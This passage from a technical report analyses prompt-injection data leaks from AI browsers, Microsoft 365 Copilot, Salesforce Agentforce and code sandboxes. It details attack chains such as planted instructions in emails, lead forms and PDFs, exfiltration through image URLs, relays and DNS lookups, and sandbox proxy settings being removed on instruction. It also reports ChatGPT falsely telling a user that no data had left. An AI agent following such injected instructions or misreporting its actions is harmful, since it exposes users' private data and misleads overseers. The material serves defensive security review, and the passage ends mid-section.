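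A classifier makes injection harder but does not rule it out. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Perplexity and two universities with Polley as a co-author, describes a small text detector trained on pairs of attacked and clean pages. The detector wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40% of clean pages, depending on the page format, and its accuracy implies that it missed roughly 2% to 8% of attacked ones. The team also had an automated attacker revise failed injections using feedback from the agent, and the revised attacks succeeded 78.79% of the time on average across the agents tested. A reviewer should therefore still draw the arrow from the web page as open.

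Perplexity dealt with a different leak path by blocking access to a private store. The security company Zenity Labs showed that a calendar invitation could make Comet read local files and send their contents out in a web address. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, Perplexity changed the browser's code to block access to local file addresses after Zenity's reports in October and November 2025. This block does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

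### Four trust zones and four crossings

In January 2026, Trail of Bits published a more general model based on its assessments of several AI browsers. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* leaves the products unnamed because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers cannot tell whether or when those vendors fixed the flaws. The model has four trust zones:

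- The chat context contains the agent's loop, the conversation history and other local state.
- Third-party servers run the language model when another company provides it.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites and documents.

The Comet leak depended on two of these zones, browsing origins (Gmail) and the external network (the attacker's server). Neither was a primary zone in the Comet review, whose two primary zones were the user's machine and Perplexity's servers. Trail of Bits then names four ways data can cross between zones.

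| Crossing | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network | Chat context | Fetching a stranger's page or PDF |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Browsing origins | Chat context | Reading the user's mail |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Chat context | Browsing origins | Logging the user in to a site |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Chat context | External network | Requesting a web address |

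INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT correspond closely to the three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta. Trail of Bits tested several combinations:

| Combination | Result | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | False information | The agent names Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon |
| INJECTION + REV_CTX_IN | Unwanted changes to the user's logins or history | The agent logs the user in to the attacker's account |
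| INJECTION + CTX_OUT | A leak of data already in the chat | The agent puts the user's name in a web address |
| INJECTION + CTX_IN + CTX_OUT | A leak of data fetched from elsewhere | The agent reads a name from a site where the user is logged in, then sends it out |

A leak can happen without a separate CTX_IN step if the private data is already in the context. For example, Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary of their Instagram page, the agent followed the message's instructions and leaked contact names or pieces of other messages.

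INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN can also lead to a leak later, without any CTX_OUT. A user who doesn't notice that they are logged in to the attacker's account may type private information into it. The agent itself sends nothing secret, so a reviewer who checked only its outgoing requests would miss the leak.

The Reddit reply in Brave's attack shows why a destination may belong in two zones. Reddit is a browsing origin with private data of its own, but strangers can read its comments. Trail of Bits counts tools that interact with web pages under CTX_OUT, which covers this case. A reviewer who treated Reddit only as one of the user's own sites could overlook the reply as an outbound channel.

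### Leaks through approved sites and search terms

Some of the browsers restricted which sites the agent could contact, and Trail of Bits found two ways around such restrictions. In the first, the testers had the agent open a non-existent subdomain of an approved site, such as Wikipedia, with the stolen data as the first part of the domain name. The DNS lookup for that name then carried the data out.

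In this version, the attacker does not run Wikipedia's name server, so they have to observe the lookup on its way there. Trail of Bits says the method works when DNS traffic is unencrypted. Someone on the same public Wi-Fi network might be able to read it, but an attacker elsewhere on the internet usually could not.

In the second method, the agent searched Google for the stolen data together with words that people almost never search for. An attacker with a page matching those words could then read the stolen data in Google Search Console, which shows site owners the searches that brought up their pages. The agent would contact only Google, which a designer might well have approved.

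The table of outbound channels for the supplier assistant listed only the search company as an observer of search queries. It should also include the owners of pages that appear in the results, because the search company passes some information to them. Trail of Bits showed that both channels can carry data but did not report how much or how reliably.

### A same-origin rule for agents

Under browsers' same-origin rule, a script on a page from one origin cannot directly read data from another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. The rule still lets people copy text between sites themselves. An agent can do this copying automatically, and a page can contain instructions telling it to.

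Wang and colleagues tested this in Comet and four other browsers. In one set of tests, the assistant first handled private data on an invented page, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then filled in a form whose owner had planted an instruction to include that data. The paper's results for these forms add up to 87 leaks in 90 Comet runs across three language models. Each combination of model and private page had only three runs, but the researchers counted a leak only if the data matched exactly.

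Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin rule to agents. The browser would keep a list of origins for each chat session and add the origin of every attachment and every page that a tool loads. Each file would count as a separate origin. The agent's permissions would then depend on the list:

- With no origins on the list, the agent can make requests freely.
- With one origin, it can make requests only to that origin.
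- With two or more, it can make no requests, because the browser cannot tell which origin influenced the model's output.

Web search returns text from many sites, so Trail of Bits would count it as several origins and allow it only when the list is empty.

This rule would have stopped the Comet exploits. The attacker's page is the first origin on the list, and the browser either refuses the redirect to Gmail or adds Gmail as a second origin. If it adds Gmail, the mail enters the context, but the agent can no longer send it anywhere. The rule would also stop the DNS leak if the browser checks the address before looking it up, because a made-up subdomain of Wikipedia is a different origin from Wikipedia.

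The proposal leaves a gap when the list has only one origin, because it counts pages and attachments but not what the user types. Suppose the user types something private into the chat and then asks for a summary of the attacker's page. The attacker's site is the only origin on the list, so the agent may send it requests that contain the private text.

The rule would also still allow leaks within one site. In the Instagram test, the agent could send the data out through Instagram's own chat. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to relying on origins, because one site may contain both private messages and public comments.

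### A task that needs two sites

Many ordinary tasks involve more than one site. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, mentions an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Under Trail of Bits' rule, once the agent has opened the recipe, it can make requests only to the recipe site, so it cannot open the grocer's. If the user attaches both pages at the start, the list has two origins and the agent cannot make any requests. If the agent starts with a web search, the results count as several origins and it cannot open any of them.

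The user could copy the ingredients by hand into a new session that opens only the grocer's site. This keeps the rule intact but leaves much of the work to the user. Zverev and colleagues wrote 56 harmless tasks for their tests, 22 of which needed data to move between origins. They deliberately included such tasks, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often real users need them.

Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard would let the shopping task continue if the user approved. It labels data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes that data to a page from another origin. It stopped every violation in Wang and colleagues' own tests, but between 53.2% and 73.2% of Zverev and colleagues' attacks succeeded against it, partly because it does not check flows within a site. Zverev and colleagues let the attacker choose the model's response whenever the model had read untrusted content,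 so their figures describe a worst case.

Zverev and colleagues' own system, SPIDES, uses labels on parts of a page to control which sites may receive their contents. It blocked all the attacks and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. But the tests used 28 invented sites with complete labels, and operators of real sites would have to add the labels. SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public, so a forgotten label could leave private messages unprotected.

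Google's design for Chrome needs no labels from site operators. Parker describes a separate component, shielded from web content, that determines which origins are relevant to the task and which of those the agent may only read. The agent could be limited to reading the recipe site but allowed to click and type on the grocer's as well. A malicious recipe might still lead the agent to put the wrong items in the cart, but the agent could not write the user's data to an unrelated site. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones. At first, Google built only a simpler version that tracked the sites where the agent could both read and write.

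Zenity later tested Chrome and four other AI browser products, including Comet. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reported in August 2026 that the researchers had struggled to make Chrome's agent open a malicious address. They succeeded only by splitting the address into pieces and having the model reassemble it. Google patched all the flaws Zenity reported.

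## Leaks through displayed replies: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce

Unlike an AI browser, an office assistant may have no tools that contact websites, but the program that displays its replies can usually reach the internet. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly used this route to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and Agentforce, Salesforce's product for running agents on a company's customer records.

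### How a picture in a reply sends data

Chat assistants usually write their replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text and adding links and pictures. To add a picture, the model writes only the picture's web address. The client (the web page or app that shows the reply) then requests the picture from the server at that address.

The address can carry private data. The host name at the start identifies the server, but whoever writes the address can put almost any text after it, and the client sends all of that text with the request. Web servers normally log each request even if they have no matching picture, and the attacker can read the data in the log.

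In the supplier example, a hostile PDF could contain an instruction for the assistant to end its summary with an image whose URL includes the lowest price in a rival's offer. When the buyer opens the summary, the browser requests the image from the supplier's server, which logs the price. The buyer might notice a broken image, but the supplier can avoid this by returning a single transparent pixel.

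The model calls no tool in this attack, so the harness's record of tool calls looks normal. The request comes from the buyer's machine, so a firewall around the harness doesn't stop it. A reviewer who draws the reply as an arrow ending at the user will miss the next arrow, from the user's client to the stranger's server.

The current HTTP standard recommends that software handle addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, enough for more than a thousand English words. Displaying one picture can send that much text in a single request, and a reply can contain several pictures. At the 20 bits per second that Kemmerer gave as a typical rate for a covert channel, sending the same text would take 8,000 × 8 / 20 = 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes.

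A link can carry data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it. Pictures load without a click, so researchers call several of the attacks below "zero-click". The user usually still has to ask the assistant something, but an ordinary question on an unrelated subject is enough.

### The content security policy

Browsers already had a defence against this kind of leak. A web server can send a page with a content security policy, an allowlist of the hosts from which the browser may load each kind of content, such as scripts or pictures. If the page that displays an assistant's replies permits pictures only from the vendor's own hosts, the browser never sends the attacker's server the request that contains the user's data in its address.

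The policy restricts where the browser can send requests, but not what they contain. An entry can also cover every subdomain of a company's domain, including servers the page's designers don't know about. The browser can't check who owns a permitted host today, or whether that host will forward the request to another server.

The policy also restricts only the browser that loaded the page. If another server later processes the reply or a file the assistant created, the policy does not affect that server's requests.

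Each permitted host is therefore an outbound channel that somebody has judged harmless. A reviewer can draw an arrow to each one and ask who controls the host now and whether it makes requests on other people's behalf. Asking the first question would have exposed the flaw in Agentforce in 2025, and asking the second would have exposed two flaws in Copilot.

### EchoLeak: an email and a Teams server

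Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found the first of the Copilot flaws and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and the researchers published their report on June 11.

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers a question, the system searches the user's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the context window. A stranger's email can therefore enter the context without the user opening it. The attacker only has to make the system likely to retrieve the email. Aim Labs did this by filling the email with passages on subjects that employees ask about, such as procedures for new staff (Willison, 2025).

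*EchoLeak*, a later case study by Reddy and Gujral of George Washington University, describes a chain of separate bypasses. The table shows how the data moves along each edge of the diagram.

| Edge | What crossed it | Control | Why the control did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker to mailbox | An email containing instructions | Ordinary mail filtering | The email contained no malware |
| Mailbox to context window | The email's text | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The instructions seemed to address a human reader |
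| Private stores to context window | Mail and files relevant to the user's question | The user's access permissions | The user was entitled to read them |
| Model to client | A reply containing a picture address with private data in it | A filter that removes outside links and pictures | The filter missed a less common Markdown form |
| Client to Microsoft Teams server | A request for the picture | The content security policy | The policy permitted the Teams host |
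| Teams server to attacker's server | A request carrying the same data | None in the browser | The browser does not control what the Teams server does |

The permissions in the third row worked as intended. Copilot read only what the user could read, so an audit of access rights would have found no fault. The problem was that the same context also contained an outsider's text. Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation", which SiliconANGLE (2025) explains as manipulating a model into leaking information beyond its intended context.

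The link filter failed for a more ordinary reason. It missed one of Markdown's two ways to write a link. Willison notes that Copilot filtered the usual form, where the address directly follows the link text, but not the form where the address appears elsewhere in the document under a label, and that images had the same gap. A filter has to catch every form that the client will turn into a request.

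The host that Microsoft's designers had treated as safe belonged to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service. Willison calls it an open redirect, meaning a page that sends the browser on to any address named in the request, while Reddy and Gujral describe a proxy, a server that fetches the address itself. The proxy fits the result better, because a browser also checks a redirect's destination against the policy but cannot check a request that a Teams server makes.

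Microsoft owned the host, but the host was only the first place the browser's request went. If the reviewer had traced the data flow one step past it, the diagram would have shown a path from Copilot's replies to any server on the internet.

Microsoft's patch closed this chain. The company's content security policy must have existed before EchoLeak, since Reddy and Gujral describe the attack as a way around it, as does Zenity. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* instead says that Microsoft introduced the policy in response to the attack.

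Reddy and Gujral recommend a stricter content security policy, better filtering of inputs and outputs, separation of the parts of a prompt, and access control based on where text came from. The access control would act earliest. A session that had read a stranger's email could lose access to confidential files, so little confidential data could leak through the picture address. This would make a mail assistant much less useful, because reading strangers' email next to the user's own documents is a large part of its work. A stricter content security policy limits users much less, but it only works if someone knows what every permitted host can do.

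### SearchLeak: a link, an early request and Bing

A year later, another firm, Varonis, got data out of the same product through a different Microsoft host. Its *SearchLeak* (2026), published on June 15, describes a chain of three flaws in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's mail, meetings and files. The victim had to click one link.

The link led to a genuine Microsoft site. Copilot treated text in the link's address as the user's request, so clicking the link submitted a prompt that the attacker had written. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection because the text was in a parameter, which is a named value in a web address. The Next Web points out that tools for blocking phishing links were unlikely to flag an address on Microsoft's own domain.

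EchoLeak's instructions arrived in a document, where Microsoft used a classifier to detect them. SearchLeak's arrived along the arrow from the user to the model, which reviewers tend to trust. The supplier diagram reflects the same assumption, since it lists the buyer's request as an input with a known author. If the assistant accepted requests through links, anyone who could send the buyer a link could write the request, so it would also count as an untrusted source.

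The attacker's request told Copilot to search for private material and put it in the address of a picture. Copilot cleaned its output before display, but the browser could begin loading the picture before the cleaning took effect. Removing the picture afterward did not help because the browser had already sent the address, with the private material in it. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

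A reviewer who inspected only the finished reply would have found no picture in it. To detect this flaw, the reviewer has to record the browser's network requests from the moment the reply begins to appear. The same applies to any assistant that displays its answer while the model is still writing it.

The browser's request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which the content security policy permitted. Bing then sent the private data in a request to an address the attacker had chosen. Getting a server to make a request that an attacker has chosen is called server-side request forgery. Web developers knew about this flaw long before AI assistants, usually as a way for outsiders to reach machines inside a company's network. In SearchLeak, the request instead went from a trusted service to an outsider.

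Varonis lists emails, meeting details, company files and one-time login codes among the data at risk. These short codes expire quickly, but an attacker who had just started a login as the victim would need only the latest one.

The Next Web reports that Microsoft registered the chain as CVE-2026-42824 on June 4 and rated it critical. Microsoft fixed it in June. Since the attack needed all three flaws, fixing any one of them would have stopped it, but any flaw left unfixed could still be used in another chain.

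### ReLeak: three more ways out of Copilot

Data later leaked through Bing again. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, which includes the team that found EchoLeak, because Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts. All three chains began with an email that Copilot read during a normal task. According to the passages of the report that TechRadar quotes, Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one that the email presented as a routine business requirement. The chains then differed in what Copilot produced and which machine contacted the attacker.

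| Flaw | What Copilot produced | What contacted the attacker's server | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-124115 | A reply with private data in a picture address | Bing | November 15 |
| CVE-2026-124132 | A file with private data in a web address | A Microsoft background service | November 11 |
| CVE-2026-78501 | Python code that sends the data | Copilot's code sandbox | September 17 |

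The first chain closely resembles EchoLeak, but uses Bing as the relay instead of Teams. (TechRadar names Teams for this chain too, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both name Bing.) Microsoft received the reports between July 29 and August 20, according to Punto Informatico. SearchLeak had already been repaired by then, so the repair had left at least one way to use Bing as a relay.

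The second chain used files that Copilot created, so it didn't need a displayed reply. Copilot could create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage and sharing services. A background service then inspected each new file and visited the addresses in it. According to Punto Informatico, this could happen after the chat had ended.

On a diagram of the session, the arrow to OneDrive seems to end at the user's private storage. A reviewer could easily leave out the background service because it isn't part of the session. The supplier assistant's shared sheet posed a similar problem, but people choose to share a sheet and can look up who has access. They may have no way of knowing that a program opens their files and follows the links inside.

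In the third chain, the designers relied on the sandbox's network isolation. Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. According to TechRadar, however, settings inside the sandbox routed programs' traffic through an intermediary, and Cato's researchers instructed Copilot to remove those settings. The code could then connect directly to the internet.

A test from inside the sandbox could miss this, because an ordinary test program would use the settings and fail to reach the outside server, making the block appear to work. The reviewer should repeat the test with the settings removed. If code in a sandbox can change whatever blocks a data flow, the diagram should show the arrow for that flow as open.

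Cato said it knew of no customers harmed by these attacks, but its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI systems and benefits from that view, but its findings support the narrower claim that a stranger's email could still enter Copilot's context. Each patch addressed a way for data to leave, and Copilot had gained new ones, such as generated files, since the first report.

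### ForcedLeak: a permitted domain for sale

The Salesforce case depended on the other question about permitted hosts, which is who controls them now. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to keep their contacts, sales and correspondence. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a business's public website. When a visitor fills it in, Salesforce creates a lead, a record of a possible customer.

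The security firm Noma found that these forms could carry instructions to Agentforce, and named the attack ForcedLeak. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the form's description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, which leaves plenty of room for instructions. An employee would later ask Agentforce about the lead. According to The Hacker News (2025), the agent carried out both the employee's request and the hidden instructions, searched the CRM for information about other leads, and put it in an image URL.

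The first edge that the designers had treated as safe ran from the CRM to the context window. A lead is stored in the company's own database alongside records that employees wrote, so its location doesn't show that a stranger supplied the text. If a reviewer draws the CRM as one data store, that store is both private and an untrusted source. A better diagram separates the fields that outsiders can fill in from those that only employees can.

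The last edge passed through the content security policy, which permitted a domain with Salesforce's name in it. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers bought it for 5 dollars, according to BeyondMachines. This gave them control of a server that browsers would contact on Agentforce's behalf, so they didn't need a relay.

The entry may have been sensible when someone added it. The domain later changed owners while the list stayed the same, and a browser checks only the domain name. A review done before the registration lapsed could have correctly marked the host as safe. The diagram should therefore record who owns each permitted host and when its registration expires, and someone has to check again after that date. Monitoring outgoing traffic might not catch the change, since Varonis observes that data could leave through the permitted domain without triggering alerts.

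Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, according to ThaiCERT. Noma confirmed in a statement, reproduced by Salesforce Ben, that Salesforce had secured the domain again, a fix that covered one host. Salesforce also introduced a more general control, Trusted URLs Enforcement, on September 8, according to BeyondMachines. Noma published its findings later that month.

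### Trusted URLs and SalesBleed

Trusted URLs is an allowlist of web addresses for the output of Agentforce and Einstein, Salesforce's other line of AI features. BeyondMachines says the services behind Agentforce enforce the list, so Salesforce can remove an unlisted address before the reply reaches a browser. This usefully supplements the content security policy, which acts only when the browser is about to make a request.

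The list also depends on Salesforce's customers. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Salesforce advised them to add any outside addresses their agents needed, or to include those addresses in the agents' instructions. Its examples include feedback forms on Google Forms. This keeps the agents' links working, but anyone can create a Google Form, so a customer who permits the whole host for the sake of one form also permits forms created by strangers.

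A year later, Zenity Labs found a way past the new control and called it SalesBleed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes an attack that began with a Web-to-Lead form, as ForcedLeak had. The attacker never had to log in to Salesforce. Antipov (2026) points out in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the instruction sat in the record until an employee asked the AI to process it.

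Zenity's instructions made the agent look up company names and deal sizes. The agent's tool for querying records could reach much more, including accounts and contacts in a typical installation. The data then left through DNS, the channel that Trail of Bits had used with made-up Wikipedia subdomains. The DNS lookup happens before any connection to the site, so data can leave even if no image loads.

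In SalesBleed, therefore, the edge outside the designers' control was a name lookup made as a side effect of displaying a reply. Trusted URLs should have prevented the lookup by removing the address from the agent's output, but Zenity had found a way to get an address past this redaction, much as Aim Labs had got one past Copilot's link filter.

Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026. Salesforce finished fixing the redaction bypass on August 18, and Zenity published its findings on September 24. The researchers warned that any agent with this combination carries the same risk. The combination is Willison's lethal trifecta, with the displayed reply as the outbound channel.

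Both of Salesforce's fixes addressed the outbound channel. For some tasks, a designer could restrict access to the private data instead. To summarize a new lead, the agent needs to read only that lead, not the rest of the CRM. If the harness let the session open only the record on the employee's screen, the attacker could recover little beyond the text they had typed into the form and any notes the employee's colleagues had added. But the agent could no longer check whether the company was already a customer, which is one of the first things a salesperson would want to know.

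## Leaks through DNS: the code sandboxes of ChatGPT and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

In SalesBleed, data escaped through a DNS lookup triggered by displaying a reply. Code running in a sandbox can also trigger a lookup, and the sandbox often holds the files the user most wants to keep private. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found this channel in the sandboxes of ChatGPT, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Claude. All three blocked ordinary web requests to outside sites, so a reviewer who tested only web requests would have marked them as closed to outbound traffic.

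### How a lookup gets out

To look up a domain name, a program sends it to a resolver, a server that the network's operator or the cloud provider usually runs. If the resolver has no stored answer, it finds the domain's authoritative name server, which holds the official records, and sends the query there. The domain's owner chooses this server and can log every query that reaches it.

Data can leave a sandbox this way in four steps:

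1. Code in the sandbox puts private data at the front of a name that ends in the attacker's domain.
2. The sandbox sends the name to the provider's resolver.
3. The resolver has no stored answer for a name that nobody has looked up before, so it forwards the query to the attacker's name server.
4. The attacker reads the data in that server's log.

A firewall that blocks direct connections to the internet does not stop this leak, because the sandbox contacts only the resolver. The resolver then contacts the attacker's server, as it would for any other name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent a lookup from AgentCore's sandbox to its own name server, where the query arrived from an address belonging to Amazon. The resolver has the same role as the Teams server in EchoLeak, so the diagram needs another arrow from the resolver to outside name servers.

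A sandbox that checks every web request can still leak data through DNS lookups. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* describes a product whose proxy refused requests to unapproved sites, but only after the lookup had happened. The program received an error, but the lookup had already sent the data out. To detect this, a reviewer needs a test domain whose authoritative name server they control, because the blocked request never reaches a web server.

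An attacker who controls the name server can also send data back in the answers to lookups, such as commands for a program in the sandbox to run. The program can then return the results in further lookups.

### How much a lookup can carry

Dots divide a domain name into labels. The DNS standard, Mockapetris's *Domain Implementation and Specification* (1987), limits a label to 63 bytes and a whole name to 255. The 255 bytes include a length byte before each label and a zero byte at the end, so a name can have at most 253 characters (Andrews, *DNS size*, 1999).

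DNS treats capital and small letters as the same, so a safe encoding uses only 32 different characters, each of which carries 5 bits. Three full labels then carry

3 × 63 × 5 = 945 bits, or about 118 bytes.

The three labels and their dots take up 192 characters, which leaves 61 for the attacker's domain and a sequence number. At 118 bytes per lookup, a 10,000-byte file needs 85 lookups.

Real tools may use less of the space in each name. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), by the security firm BeyondTrust, describes a tool that put at most 60 characters of data in each name. It used a denser encoding of 6 bits a character, which works only if capital letters arrive unchanged. The last row of the table shows the effect of a hypothetical limit of 20 characters of data per name.

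| Data in each name | Bytes per lookup | Lookups for a 10,000-byte file | Lookups for a 40-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 characters at 5 bits | 118 | 85 | 1 |
| 60 characters at 6 bits | 45 | 223 | 1 |
| 20 characters at 5 bits | 12.5 | 800 | 4 |

DNS is a narrow channel compared with a picture address, which can carry about 8,000 bytes in one request, but it is wide for a covert channel. At ten lookups a second, an arbitrary but modest rate, three full labels per name give 9,440 bits per second, nearly twice the worst case Kemmerer reported. The whole file would take under nine seconds to send. A password or an access key fits in a single lookup, which would be hard to notice among those from ordinary programs.

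### ChatGPT: a leak behind three safeguards

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, published on March 30, 2026, begins with the safeguards OpenAI had described. Web search was not supposed to include sensitive chat content in its queries. ChatGPT's Python environment could not make direct requests to the internet. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that developers set up for other people, could send data to outside services through a feature called Actions, but only after the user saw the destination and the data and approved.

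An outside test in January 2026 supported the second of these claims. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, Willison (2026) reported that the sandbox blocked web requests from Python and other user code. Package managers could fetch software through internal proxies, and a separate tool could download files from some public addresses. A data-flow diagram would show these as two narrow, supervised channels, and a reviewer could reasonably have looked no further.

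Check Point found that the sandbox could still look up domain names. In its first demonstration, the user pasted a malicious prompt into a chat, as people do with prompts that promise better results or free access to paid features. After that, every new message could leak. The attacker could choose to receive the user's words, text from uploaded files, or the model's summaries and conclusions.

The channel's limited capacity matters less when the model can summarize a file before sending it. An attacker who wants to know what a long contract commits a company to can have the model condense it to a few sentences, which may fit in two or three lookups. The estimate of 85 lookups is for sending the whole file.

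In the second demonstration, the instructions were built into a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and received an assessment. Meanwhile, the researchers' server received the name and the assessment. This case is closer to Lampson's original problem than most prompt injection, because the attacker owns the program that the customer gives confidential data to. OpenAI does not let GPT builders read users' conversations, but the DNS channel let a builder receive data from them.

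The user then asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere. ChatGPT replied that it had not, and that the file was stored only in a secure internal location. Check Point explains that the model assumed the sandbox couldn't send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer to resist or seek approval for. The attacker's instructions were also in the context and may have affected the answer. The model generated its reply from that context, not from a record of network traffic. To find out whether data left, a reviewer has to check the resolver's log or the server that would have received the data.

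Check Point also used the channel to run commands in the sandbox. The results went to Check Point's server and never appeared in the chat, so checks on the model's replies could not catch them.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. Check Point does not say how the fix works. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously, but this is only mildly reassuring because victims would have seen nothing unusual.

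### AgentCore: "complete isolation" with lookups allowed

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a set of services for building and running agents from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. One of them, Code Interpreter, runs an agent's code in a small virtual machine. In Public mode, the code can reach the whole internet. In VPC mode, it runs inside a private network that the customer configures. Sandbox mode needs much less configuration, and AWS originally described it as providing "complete isolation with no external access."

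BeyondTrust tested this claim on September 1, 2025, by having code in the sandbox request an outside address. The request appeared to fail, but the DNS lookup reached the researchers' server. Sandbox mode allowed lookups of the two record types that hold IP addresses, which was enough to send data both ways. AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, so BeyondTrust built one. Commands entered the sandbox a few characters at a time, disguised as IP addresses, and the results left in the domain names it looked up. The attack began with instructions in a spreadsheet file, which influenced the code the agent wrote to analyse the file.

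Unit 42 reached the same finding in a different way and reported it to AWS on November 17, 2025. Its researchers noticed that the virtual machine's settings included a web address for uploading logs to S3, Amazon's storage service. A machine has to look up S3's name to upload logs there, which seemed inconsistent with a complete lack of outside access. The researchers looked up an Amazon name, then Google's, then one of their own, and all three lookups worked. A reviewer can apply this reasoning to any sandbox by listing what the provider needs from it, such as logs, updates or storage, and working out which network services each requires.

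The damage depended on what the code could read. On AWS, a program gets its permissions from a role, and Code Interpreter needs one to use most of a customer's data. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore could read every S3 bucket (a container for files) in the customer's account and had full access to its DynamoDB databases and stored secrets. Other parts of AgentCore need broader permissions than Code Interpreter does, but all of them could use the same role. A developer who reused the default role would have given Code Interpreter access to the company's passwords, even if it was only needed for analysing spreadsheets.

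In a second article, Unit 42 reports that the toolkit's default role also let an agent read the memories of every other agent in the account, download their program files and run code in any of the account's code interpreters. Each interpreter has its own role, so an agent could reach data its own role did not cover by running code in an interpreter with wider permissions. A reviewer therefore has to list the private stores of every interpreter the agent can use. AWS told Unit 42 that the default roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation.

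AWS took more than seven months to close the DNS channel. It deployed a first fix on November 1, 2025, but had withdrawn it by November 17 "due to other factors". On December 23 it told BeyondTrust that it would change the description of Sandbox mode instead. AWS explained publicly that S3 operations needed DNS. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that AWS considered the lookups intended functionality, although the issue had a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. AWS advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode.

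According to the new text, as Unit 42 quotes it, the interpreter could use S3 and "perform DNS resolution." A reviewer who read the page could now add DNS to a data-flow diagram as an outbound channel, but few developers would understand from those three words that their files could leave the sandbox. The channel also stayed open in sandboxes already in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* quotes Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, who advised administrators to list their interpreters and immediately move any that handled critical data to VPC mode.

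BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and AWS closed the channel on April 15. BeyondTrust's update that month says data can no longer be sent out through DNS. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms this with a separate test, in which S3's name still resolved but Google's did not. A later version of AWS's *Resource management* documentation no longer mentions DNS resolution and describes Sandbox mode as having "limited external network access to AWS services."

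### Claude Code: commands approved in advance

The DNS flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, arose when commands ran directly on the developer's computer, with its normal internet connection, rather than in a sandbox. The main control was the developer's approval. Claude Code could read files in the current project without asking. It asked before running most commands, but not those on a list that Anthropic had approved in advance.

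Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, the original disclosure, found four common network programs on that list. They are used to check whether a machine responds or to find its address, and all four look up any hostname they are given. Instructions hidden in a source file could therefore make Claude Code read a secret key from a settings file and send it out as part of a hostname, without asking the developer. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes it to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands."

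These programs change nothing on the developer's computer, which is probably why someone considered them safe. But they are unsafe when judged by who can observe their effects, because the owner of the name server sees every lookup. The researcher found the four by giving Claude the list and asking which commands an attacker could misuse. Anthropic could have done the same check in a few minutes.

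In the tests, Claude refused to contact domains well known for security testing but accepted one that was not known for it. A reviewer who used a popular testing service might therefore have recorded the channel as blocked, when the only obstacle was the model's training.

The researcher reported the flaw on May 26, 2025, and Anthropic had fixed it by June 6, in version 1.0.4. The researcher had proposed removing the four programs from the list so that Claude Code would ask the developer before running them. Asking helps only if the developer reads the whole command before approving it and knows that a command for testing a connection can leak a key.

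### Removing, filtering or restricting lookups

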